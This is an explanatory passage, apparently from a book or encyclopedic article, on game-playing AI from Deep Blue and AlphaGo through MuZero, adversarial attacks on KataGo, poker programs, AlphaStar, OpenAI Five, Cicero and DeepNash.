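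Ensmenger agrees that computer chess produced little fundamental theory and drew attention away from more useful approaches to AI. Schaeffer and colleagues are more positive, arguing that researchers learned from games how much search can achieve with very little specialised knowledge, and that search methods have since helped with planning, optimisation and biology. These judgements are compatible, because search is useful for many problems with exact rules and a clear goal, but its success at chess explained little about how people play well with far less calculation.

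### The AI effect

The AI effect is the habit of no longer calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote a remark attributed to McCarthy: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." Shannon anticipated the problem in 1950. He wrote that because people generally believed good chess required thought, a successful chess machine would force them either to accept that machines might think or to narrow their idea of thinking.

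Even IBM said on its website about the matches that Deep Blue did not use AI. *Does Deep-Blue use AI?* (1997) argued that this claim was wrong, typical of a wider habit, and harmful to the field.

Some people see the AI effect as moving the goalposts. The technology forecaster Paul Saffo asked in 1996 what "the new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested playing Go or completing a tax return without prompting an audit. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), the AI researcher Drew McDermott argued against the common practice of dismissing Deep Blue because it only searched "blindly" and did not understand chess. He replied that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not intelligent themselves. No single brain cell understands chess, for example. People also can't observe most of what their own brains do, so the feeling that a good move just comes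 to mind is poor evidence about how they found it.

Others think people learned something about chess from Deep Blue. "I used to think chess required thought," Hofstadter said in 1996. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but he no longer believed that deep thinking was the only way to play well. Time's *How Hard Is Chess* similarly compared chess with arithmetic. Calculators showed that sums can be done without a mind, even though people need theirs to do them.

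Hofstadter and McDermott both compared Deep Blue to an aeroplane, but drew opposite conclusions. Hofstadter thought a machine could play chess without thinking, just as a plane could fly without flapping its wings. McDermott replied to such doubts that denying Deep Blue thought about chess was like denying that a plane flies. They agreed that the machine worked differently from a person, but disagreed about whether to call what it did "thinking".

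The evidence supports Hofstadter on the narrower point that it was reasonable to stop using chess as a test of general intelligence in machines. His 1979 prediction had assumed that only a system with general intelligence could play chess at the highest level, and Deep Blue showed that this was false. Deep Blue may still have had intelligence of some kind. Simon thought it did, because it combined enormous calculation with some ability to select what was worth examining. The philosopher John Searle disagreed, arguing that human intelligence requires consciousness and that a better chess machine was no more important than a better pocket calculator.

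McDermott called Deep Blue "a little bit" intelligent because it knew a great deal about an extremely narrow subject. Its knowledge was so narrow, Davis noted, that it could not have answered a beginner's question such as whether a bishop on a black square can ever reach a white one, even though every bishop move it searched kept the bishop on the same colour.

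## Go and learning by self-play

In 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov, good amateurs could still easily beat the best Go programs. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat top players in 2015 and 2016 by combining tree search with neural networks. It learned partly by self-play, training on games it played against itself. DeepMind's later systems learned entirely this way, and the method also worked for chess and other games. Researchers have since found simple tactics that defeat some of the strongest self-taught Go programs but that amateurs can defend against.

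### Why alpha-beta failed at Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and an opponent who fills the last one captures the group.

Alpha-beta search, which Deep Blue and Chinook used, looks several moves ahead and then estimates who is winning. Both steps are difficult in Go. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, so even in the best case an eight-ply search evaluates roughly 250⁴ (3.9 billion) positions, compared with 1.5 million in chess. A game lasts about 150 moves, so eight plies cover only a small part of it.

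In chess, counting the pieces gives a usable first estimate of who is ahead. Go stones are all alike, and the value of a group depends on whether the opponent can eventually capture it, which may not be clear for dozens of moves. Nobody had found a formula that judged such positions well.

The first big improvement came from Monte Carlo tree search, which the French researcher Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006. The program evaluates a position by playing the game to the end many times with fast, partly random moves and counting how often each side wins. It runs more of these playouts on moves that have done well, so it searches promising lines more deeply. These programs reached the level of strong amateurs. In 2014 Coulom guessed that a program would need about ten more years to beat a top professional.

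### AlphaGo's two kinds of network

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added convolutional networks. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes "policy networks" that select moves and "value networks" that evaluate positions.

A policy network takes in the board and gives each move a probability. DeepMind first trained one on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players. It predicted the human's next move 57% of the time, compared with about 44% for the best earlier programs. The team then improved a copy by self-play, adjusting its weights to make moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games, but the original was better at guiding the search, probably because people play a wider range of reasonable moves.

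The value network estimates who will win from a given position. When the team first trained it, the network fitted quirks of its training data. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same winner, so the network memorised games. Its error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million self-play games and retrained the network on one position from each. Both errors were then about 0.23.

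### How the search chooses a move

For each move it plays, AlphaGo repeats a four-step simulation many thousands of times:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program follows the most promising move at each point until it reaches the edge of the tree it has built so far.
2. **Expansion.** It adds a new position to the tree, and the policy network gives each move from there a probability, called its prior.
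3. **Evaluation.** It estimates who is winning in the new position. AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout.
4. **Backup.** It adds the estimate to the running average of every move on the path it followed, and counts one more visit to each.

During selection, the program picks the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

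Q is the average result of the move so far, P is its prior, and N is its number of visits. The total visits cover all moves from the same position, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The second part of the formula is a bonus for moves that the policy network favours but the search has not yet examined much.

Suppose a position has two sensible moves, A and B, which the search has visited 16 times in total. Let c be 1, and let Q run from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

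| Move | Average result, Q | Prior, P | Visits, N | Bonus | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.55 | 0.7 | 13 | 0.7 × 4/14 = 0.20 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.3 × 4/4 = 0.30 | 0.80 |

A has the better average, but the program selects B because it has examined B only three times. If the new position it reaches looks bad, with an estimate of 0.30, B's average drops to 0.45 and its bonus to 0.25, for a score of 0.70. A's score is now 0.76, so the next simulation goes to A. If the estimate were 0.90 instead, B's average would rise to 0.60 and the program would keep exploring B.

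When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. This is safer than playing the move with the highest average, which may come from only a few lucky simulations.

### The matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in formal games, becoming the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go. AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in the match than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, because the policy network directed the search towards plausible moves.

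Fan was far from the world's best, so the more important test came in March 2016 in Seoul, against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the previous decade. AlphaGo won 4–1. Its best-known move was the 37th of the second game, a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would normally have played closer to the edge. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), recalls that commentators first thought the move was a mistake, but that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place.

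AlphaGo's policy network had estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would choose that move. The program could still find it because the selection rule gives an unvisited move a bonus that grows with the total number of visits, so even a very unlikely move eventually gets a trial. With c equal to 1, a prior of 1 in 10,000 gives a bonus of 0.1 after a million visits. If the trial goes well, the move's average result can lead the search to select it repeatedly.

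Lee won the fourth game with an equally unexpected move, the 78th. AlphaGo replied badly, but its value network still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and the estimate did not drop sharply until around move 87. According to Fortune (2016), Lee admitted he had underestimated the program, and Hassabis said the loss would help the team find AlphaGo's weaknesses.

A 4–1 score corresponds to an Elo lead of about 240 points, but five games are too few to measure a difference in strength precisely. Later results left little doubt that AlphaGo was stronger than the best human players. An improved version won 60 games in a row against professionals online, and in May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0.

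The win came much earlier than many specialists expected. Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought a victory over a professional was at least a decade away, and Hassabis says the same of the match with Lee. Both statements come from DeepMind, but Coulom had also guessed ten years, and the win came less than two years after his guess.

### AlphaGo Zero: no human games

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, started with random weights and learned only from self-play. It combined the original AlphaGo's policy and value networks into one network with two outputs, and dropped the playouts. The network received the recent positions of the stones, without the hand-designed features that AlphaGo had used.

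At each move of a training game, the program ran 1,600 simulations and recorded what share of the visits each move received. At the end it recorded the winner. Training then adjusted the network to reduce this loss, together with a small penalty on large weights:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

z is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not, and v is the network's prediction of z. For each move, π is its share of the search's visits and p is its prior. The first part of the loss trains the network to predict winners, and the second trains it to give high priors to the moves the search visited most.

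Suppose the network gives two moves priors of 0.7 and 0.3, but the search spends 400 visits on the first and 1,200 on the second. The targets are then 0.25 and 0.75. As training moves the priors towards those targets, the second part of the loss falls from 0.99 to a minimum of 0.56. The next time a similar position arises, the search starts with a better guess and can spend its simulations looking further ahead, so it produces a better target, and the cycle repeats.

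After training for three days on 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had played Lee. It ran on four TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips, while its opponent ran on 48. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 of 100 games against the version that had won all 60 of its online games. The larger network's Elo rating was 5,185 with search but only 3,055 without. Much of its strength therefore came from looking ahead, as Deep Blue's did, although it examined far fewer positions than Deep Blue.

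The team also trained the same kind of network on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but lost when the two played. Human examples, which had helped the original AlphaGo get started, turned out to be unnecessary.

Through self-play, AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a different order from people. Beginners learn about ladders, zigzag chases that can run across the board, in their first lessons. AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training, when it already played well in other respects.

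### AlphaZero: the same method for three games

Later in 2017, DeepMind applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes the program, AlphaZero, which received the rules of each game but no opening book, human games or evaluation formula. It reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours. The table shows its results over 100 games against a leading program in each.

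| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days' training | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after only four hours of training, but it used a lot of computation in that time. The team used 5,000 TPUs to generate the games, for a total of 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip. Another 64 TPUs trained the network.

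AlphaZero searched about 80,000 chess positions a second during play, and Stockfish about 70 million. Chess players objected that the match had handicapped Stockfish with a fixed minute per move and too little memory. DeepMind later published the results of a 1,000-game match under fairer conditions. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, which was a clear lead but much smaller than the first result suggested.

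### MuZero: no rules for looking ahead

AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to work out the position after each move. MuZero, which DeepMind published in full in 2020, had to learn to predict the consequences of each move.

MuZero first turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers. A second part takes this list and a possible move, and predicts a new list for the resulting situation and any points the move earns. A third part gives the priors and the value, as in AlphaZero. The search runs entirely on these lists. Training requires only that the predicted points, moves and outcomes match what happens in real play, so the lists need not contain enough information to redraw the board.

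MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and did slightly better in Go. It also played 57 Atari video games, whose exact rules would be hard for a designer to write out. It set a new record for average score and beat the previous best system on 42 of the games. It scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must complete a long series of correct actions before earning any points.

MuZero still depended partly on the real rules. A simulator enforced them during practice and gave the program the list of legal moves in the actual position. The program could work without the rules only while it was looking ahead.

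### What generalised

The same method worked for each game, but each game required its own training run, which started from random weights and produced a separate network. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, states that a trained shogi network cannot play Go well. AlphaZero's chess network scored 4,672 possible chess moves and its Go network scored 362 Go moves, so the chess network had no output for a Go move, just as the Bell Labs digit reader had no output for a letter.

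| System | Learned from human games? | Used given rules to look ahead? | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Yes | Yes | Go |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | Yes | Go |
| AlphaZero | No | Yes | Go, chess, shogi |
| MuZero | No | No | Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games |

Even so, the method was far more general than Deep Blue's chess-only design. For each new game, AlphaZero's engineers had to supply the rules, a way to represent the board and moves as numbers, and a setting for how much to explore. According to the book, the same network design, trained separately on each game, must contain some general ability to learn.

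Hassabis links AlphaGo to the protein-structure program AlphaFold and the theorem prover AlphaProof. He also writes that AlphaZero could master any two-player game with perfect information, but DeepMind's paper tested it on three. In each, the program could play millions of practice games quickly, see the whole board and get an exact score at the end. Its success in those games is weak evidence about tasks where practice is slow or the result can't be scored exactly.

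Within Go, a trained network can be somewhat flexible. KataGo, an open-source program that learns by self-play, uses the same network for many board sizes, sets of rules and handicap games. Its developers trained it on all of these.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

KataGo is much stronger than any person at ordinary Go, so researchers used it to test whether a superhuman program could still have serious weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the attacker, solely to beat KataGo.

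The attacker learned in much the same way as AlphaZero, but played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. In its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could give that network any position but had no access to the network's weights. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones.

The first attacker exploited the scoring rules. It induced KataGo to pass too early, then ended the game by passing too. KataGo had surrounded most of the board but had not removed the attacker's scattered stones, so under the computer rules it got no points for that territory. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. A simple restriction on passing stopped the attack completely.

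The team then trained a new attacker against the restricted version, and this attacker found a weakness in KataGo's play itself. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo fails to defend, and the attacker captures the entire ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

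More simulations per move, which Go programmers call visits, helped KataGo less than one might expect. The attacker won all 1,048 games against the restricted version with search turned off and 95.7% of games against it at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. It won 72% of 50 games against the ordinary version at 10 million visits, which would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

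The attacker was a poor Go player. KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs, who beat the attacker, which beats KataGo. Elo ratings can't describe this cycle, because each player would need a higher rating than the one it beats. KataGo's superhuman rating therefore describes its results against ordinary opponents and doesn't guarantee that it will play well against every opponent.

A person could also learn the trick. CHAI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023) names the amateur player Kellin Pelrine, a member of the research team. Pelrine studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Pelrine won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. With that advantage, a professional would be almost certain to beat any opponent.

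The world's top-ranked player recently needed a head start to beat KataGo at ordinary Go. 권 (2026), in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*, reports that Shin Jin-seo lost the first game of a three-game match in July 2026 but won the next two. Shin started with two extra stones, which 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) values at about 17 points. Shin also had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. In the second game, Shin tried to settle large areas early and protect the lead, and said afterwards that defeat had seemed likely at one stage. The match suggests that a top professional with plenty of time is closer to KataGo than many people assumed, but still weaker in an even game.

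### How later defences fared

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with threatened rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning. A KataGo network from May 2023 beat it in all 50 games using only 32 visits per move. But Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it began winning again with a slightly different version of the same attack.

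Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two more. In the first, they alternately trained KataGo against the latest attacker and the attacker against the improved KataGo, over nine rounds. In the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case convolution caused the weakness. The transformer program played at about the level of top professionals when it searched deeply.

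| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Practice positions, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
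| Nine-round arms race | Last attacker in the race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from the team's own summary, *Beyond the Board* (2024). In the "gift" attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. It then cannot recapture because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position, even though its network's input includes information about which moves that rule forbids.

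The defences helped. More search made most attacks less successful, and some attackers stopped improving before they could beat a defended network that searched deeply. But a determined attacker always found an attack that worked, often using far less computing power than it took to train the defender. In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them, which limited how many attacks the team could include.

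### A missing concept or a gap in training?

On one reading, KataGo lacks a concept that people have. Tseng and colleagues note that amateurs easily learn to recognise a ring in danger, while KataGo failed to do so even after training on many examples. Changing the ring's size or the stones inside it makes little difference to a person, but it was enough to defeat the defended networks again.

A comment on *natural abstractions are real, but finding them is hard* suggests how this could happen. One way to count a group's liberties is to move from each stone to its neighbours, adding up the empty points. This can work well in a group without loops. In a ring, the count returns to its starting point and, without a record of the stones already visited, begins again. A ring with four liberties would then seem to have eight, and look safer than it is. The shortcut needs less memory than a correct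 count, and large rings are so rare that it would seldom lose a game. The comment offers this as a hypothesis without direct evidence, but it fits KataGo's confidence just before it loses the ring.

The other reading is that KataGo has an ordinary gap in its training, like a digit reader that has never been shown foreign handwriting. In self-play, a program faces only opponents that play the way it does. If neither side attacks rings, neither learns to defend them. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, since the transformer had the same weakness. A few practice positions were also enough to stop any particular attack. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal signals for two positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed or broke a ring. The signals differed mainly in a few places in the network, and training on ring positions changed them there,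 so the network could learn at least something about rings.

The attack also puts KataGo in a situation no human player faces, because the attacker practised at great length against an opponent that could not learn from its losses. A person who lost a large ring would probably be more careful in the next game, while KataGo's weights stay the same until someone retrains it. Since nobody can play Go perfectly, any player that stops learning must have some weakness to find.

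The two readings are compatible, because a gap in training can leave a program without a concept. The gap explains why KataGo had the weakness, but it doesn't fully explain why the weakness survived nine rounds of training in which about a fifth of the games were against attackers. By then the network had trained on many threatened rings, yet it still lost to new ones that a person would have handled in the same way as the earlier ones. It had probably learned to defend against particular kinds of ring without learning a rule that covered them all. Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might make attacks take too much computation to find, which would protect KataGo in practice even if it never learned the rule.

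The KataGo project has since released its own transformer networks, and the Go analysis service AI Sensei reports that they misread complicated fights less often. This improves ordinary play, but the earlier transformer's 78% loss rate is a reason to test the new networks against trained attackers before assuming they are safe from the ring trick.

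## Games with hidden information, many players or conversation

Go suits programs that learn by self-play because it has only two players, who both see the whole board and have nothing to negotiate. Other games suit self-play less well. Poker and Stratego players have cards or pieces that their opponents can't see. The video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 also hide information, and they run in real time. Diplomacy has seven players who bargain with one another. Between 2017 and 2025, researchers built strong programs for all five games. Each program learned at least partly by self-play, but none used AlphaZero's method unchanged.

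### Why a poker player has to be unpredictable

Every Go position has at least one best move, and a player loses nothing by always choosing it. Poker may have no such move, because opponents learn to fold if a player bets only with strong cards and to call if the player bluffs every time. Brown and Sandholm write in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that the value of an action depends on the probability of playing it.

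Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. Anyone who always plays rock will lose to an opponent who always plays paper. The only strategy that no opponent can exploit is to choose each option at random a third of the time. When both players do this, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can do better by changing strategy alone. If the rules of a two-player game favour neither side and one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy will at least break even on average against any opponent.

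Ordinary tree search can miss the best strategy in a game with hidden information. Brown and Sandholm (2019) describe a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player chooses first, in secret. If a search program assumes that the opponent will choose each option a third of the time, then rock, paper and scissors all have an average value of zero. The program might therefore play rock every time, and an opponent could then always win by playing paper.

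### Two rounds of regret matching

Regret matching is a way to learn a good mixture of actions. After each round, the program calculates each action's regret, which is what that action would have scored minus the average score of the mixture it used. The program adds up each action's regrets from all rounds so far, then plays each action in proportion to its total, counting negative totals as zero.

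In the example below, a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The opponent plays rock in the first round and scissors in the second.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chance of playing it, round 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Score against rock | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Regret, round 1 (average score 0) | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Chance of playing it, round 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Score against scissors | +1 | −1 | 0 |
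| Regret, round 2 (average score −1) | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| Total regret | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| Chance of playing it, round 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

After round 1, only paper has a positive total, so the program switches entirely to paper in round 2 and loses to scissors. Rock would have scored 2 points more, and scissors 1 point more. The totals are now 2 for rock, 1 for paper and 0 for scissors, so in round 3 the program plays rock with probability two thirds and paper with probability one third.

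The mixture can keep swinging, but if two copies of the program play each other for long enough, the average of the mixtures each copy has used approaches one third for each option.

Poker programs extend the idea with counterfactual regret minimisation, which keeps separate totals for every decision in the game. After a practice hand, the program goes back over one player's decisions and works out what the other actions would have earned, which is possible because it has access to both players' strategies.

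### Libratus and Pluribus

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University used this method in Libratus, a program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player has two hidden cards and bets over four rounds as shared cards appear on the table. The game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to store a regret total for each.

Libratus therefore began with a simplified game that treated similar bets and similar hands as identical. For the last round, it sorted 2.4 billion possible combinations of cards into 1.25 million groups. It then played this simplified game against itself to produce a rough strategy, called the blueprint, for the whole game.

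In the later rounds of a real hand, Libratus computed a more detailed strategy for its current situation. It could not do this in isolation, because an opponent who saw a weakness there could play earlier rounds differently to reach it. The calculation therefore gave the opponent a hypothetical choice for every possible hand, either to play on against the new strategy or to take the amount that the blueprint predicted for that hand. Libratus then searched for a strategy that made playing on unattractive.

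Brown and Sandholm tested this precaution on three smaller forms of poker. They measured losses to a perfect opponent in big blinds, the compulsory bet that sets the stakes. In one of the three games, the blueprint alone lost 4.1 big blinds per hundred hands. Adding search without the precaution raised the loss to 39.7, while adding it with the precaution cut the loss to 1.0.

An earlier program from the same group, Claudico, lost to professionals in 2015, and Communications of the ACM reports that the researchers scrapped it and started again. In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four specialists in the two-player game, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. Each night it calculated responses to bet sizes that the professionals had used often but that were missing from the blueprint. It won by 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands and beat each of the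 four individually. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, it finished $1,766,250 in chips ahead. A margin that large over so many hands is very unlikely to be luck.

Two years later Brown and Sandholm introduced Pluribus, which plays against five opponents at once. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees breaking even. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which everyone picks a point on a ring and tries to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many, and players who each choose a different one will probably not end up evenly spaced.

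Pluribus used regret minimisation anyway. When it looked ahead, its search allowed each player to finish the hand in any of four styles: the blueprint strategy, or a version of it that folded, called or raised more often. This made Pluribus less likely to choose a predictable strategy that one of those styles could exploit.

In the main test, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. After a statistical correction for some of the luck, it won 4.8 big blinds per hundred hands, with a standard error of 2.5. In another test, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program and lost an average of 3.2 big blinds per hundred hands, with a standard error of 1.5. Both margins are only about twice the standard error, so the evidence is weaker than for Libratus.

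Pluribus also needed little computing power. Calculating its blueprint took 12,400 processor-core hours, which would have cost about $144 to rent. It ran on two processors during play, compared with 100 for Libratus.

### StarCraft II and a league of opponents

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, seeing only what is near their own units. They have about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. The neural network in DeepMind's program AlphaStar chose actions based on what it had observed so far, without searching ahead.

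Self-play alone has a particular weakness in this game. Its strategies can beat one another in a circle, as rock, paper and scissors do, so a program that practises only against its latest version can go round and round without getting better overall. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, addressed this with a league of programs that had different jobs:

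- **Main agents** were the players the team wanted to improve. They practised against themselves and against past members of the league, especially those that often beat them.
- **Main exploiters** trained to find weaknesses in the main agents.
- **League exploiters** looked for strategies that no member of the league could beat.

An exploiter only had to find something its opponents handled badly, and did not have to be a good all-round player. The same was true of the attacker that later beat KataGo, but an exploiter's opponents could learn from their losses. The league trained 12 programs at a time for 44 days, each on 32 TPUs, and saved almost 900 versions as opponents.

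AlphaStar also relied heavily on data from human players. It first learned to imitate players from 971,000 recorded games, which placed it above 84% of ranked players. Later training rewarded it for following human strategies and penalised it for straying too far from human play. In a smaller experiment, the version that used human data in all these ways had an Elo rating of 1,540, while one with no human data reached only 149. Random practice was unlikely to discover a useful plan that takes thousands of correct steps.

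The final version of AlphaStar played 90 anonymous games on the public server, 30 with each of the game's three races. Its ratings put it above 99.8% of ranked players and in Grandmaster, the top league, but they don't show that it was better than the best professionals. Because the games were anonymous, opponents had little chance to study its habits, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how it would fare against repeated attempts to exploit it.

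StarCraft programs are difficult to compare with people because they can act much faster. Some earlier programs performed tens of thousands of actions per minute or viewed the whole map at once. DeepMind limited AlphaStar to 22 separate actions in five seconds and made it move a camera around the map. AlphaStar took about 110 milliseconds to act on what it observed and waited an average of 370 milliseconds between observations. A professional player approved these conditions, but AlphaStar could still select units anywhere on the map more flexibly than a person can. Vinyals and colleagues concede that such matches have no generally accepted standard of fairness.

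AlphaStar played the full game with all three races, but on only four of the seven maps then in use. Google DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) nevertheless describes the achievement as "without any game restrictions".

### Dota 2 and very large-scale training

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five, in which each player controls a hero with special abilities. A match lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI built its program, OpenAI Five, mainly by applying existing learning methods on an enormous scale. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes ten months of training that used as much computation as a machine doing a million billion calculations a second would perform in about 770 days.

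Five copies of one network controlled the five heroes. The program played 80% of its practice games against its current version and 20% against older ones, which made it less likely to forget how to beat earlier strategies. Each game involved about 20,000 steps, so a reward only for winning would have given little information about which actions had helped. The team therefore also rewarded intermediate results, such as collecting resources.

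The game's publisher changed the rules during those ten months, and the team often changed the network. Each time, the engineers adapted the trained weights to the new version instead of starting again. They called this surgery and did it more than 20 times, including for a switch to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the most important match. The trained system therefore transferred between versions of one game, but a new network trained from scratch on the final version used about a fifth of the computation and won more than 98% of games against the original.

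In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of those games, which counted as wins for the program, but it also won 99% of the rest. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once.

The games used a simplified version of Dota 2, with 17 heroes to choose from instead of 117 and without several items that let a player control extra units. The program bought its equipment according to hand-written rules. It received all its information at once as lists of numbers, while a person has to click around the map to find some of it. Its average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, slightly faster than the typical human time of about 250. Berner and colleagues did not think the differences in information gave it a significant advantage, but Vinyals and colleagues criticised the simplified rules, the scripted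 parts and the lack of a camera.

Brown and Sandholm raised a different objection in July 2019, before DeepMind published the final version of AlphaStar. They wrote that people who gained experience against the Dota 2 and StarCraft programs had learned to beat them. They suggested, as a likely reason, that neither training method was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that plays Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information. The program learned only from self-play and a reward for winning, without human games, a league or intermediate rewards. After seven days of training on four graphics chips, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The result shows that real-time games with hidden information don't always require AlphaStar's extra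 methods, though it doesn't show that the same approach would have worked for StarCraft II.

### Diplomacy and the need for allies

Diplomacy is a board game about conquering Europe. Before each turn, the seven players hold private conversations and make promises they are free to break. Then everyone moves at the same time. A player can rarely make progress without help from someone else's armies.

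Self-play can fail in these games even with unlimited computing power, because copies of a program may develop habits that people find strange. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that an algorithm that was superhuman in a two-player version without conversation did badly in games with several people, because it had not learned how human allies expected it to behave.

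Their team at Meta built Cicero, which joined a language model to a planner. It produced a message in four stages:

1. The program predicted every player's likely moves from the board and the conversations so far.
2. The planner chose a good move for Cicero, along with a move by the other player that would help Cicero and that the other player might plausibly make. This pair of moves was called an intent.
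3. The language model wrote a message that fitted the intent. If Cicero planned to enter Bulgaria with Italy's help, for instance, the message might ask Italy for support.
4. Filters removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or would harm Cicero's position.

The planner learned by self-play, with a penalty for departing too far from human behaviour. The 2.7-billion-parameter language model trained first on internet text and then on more than 40,000 human games containing 12.9 million messages. To teach it how words relate to plans, the team used another model to label each message with the moves it implied.

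Linking the language model to the planner made the messages more useful. Experts judged 76% of messages consistent with Cicero's plan when the model had only the conversation, 83% when it also had the board position, and 93% when it had the intent as well. Even then, they rated only 37% of the unfiltered messages as particularly high quality.

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Some people in the league did better, so its play was strong but not superhuman.

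### Stratego before and after search

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. A Texas hold'em opponent can have only 1,326 different hands, so a program can keep track of the probability of each. A Stratego opponent can have more than 10³³ arrangements, which is too many to track this way.

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a DeepMind program that uses no search. DeepNash learned by self-play, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference strategy. The penalty kept the learning from cycling between strategies, so it settled on a stable one. That strategy became the next reference, and the process began again. In simple games, repeating this process provably leads to an equilibrium.

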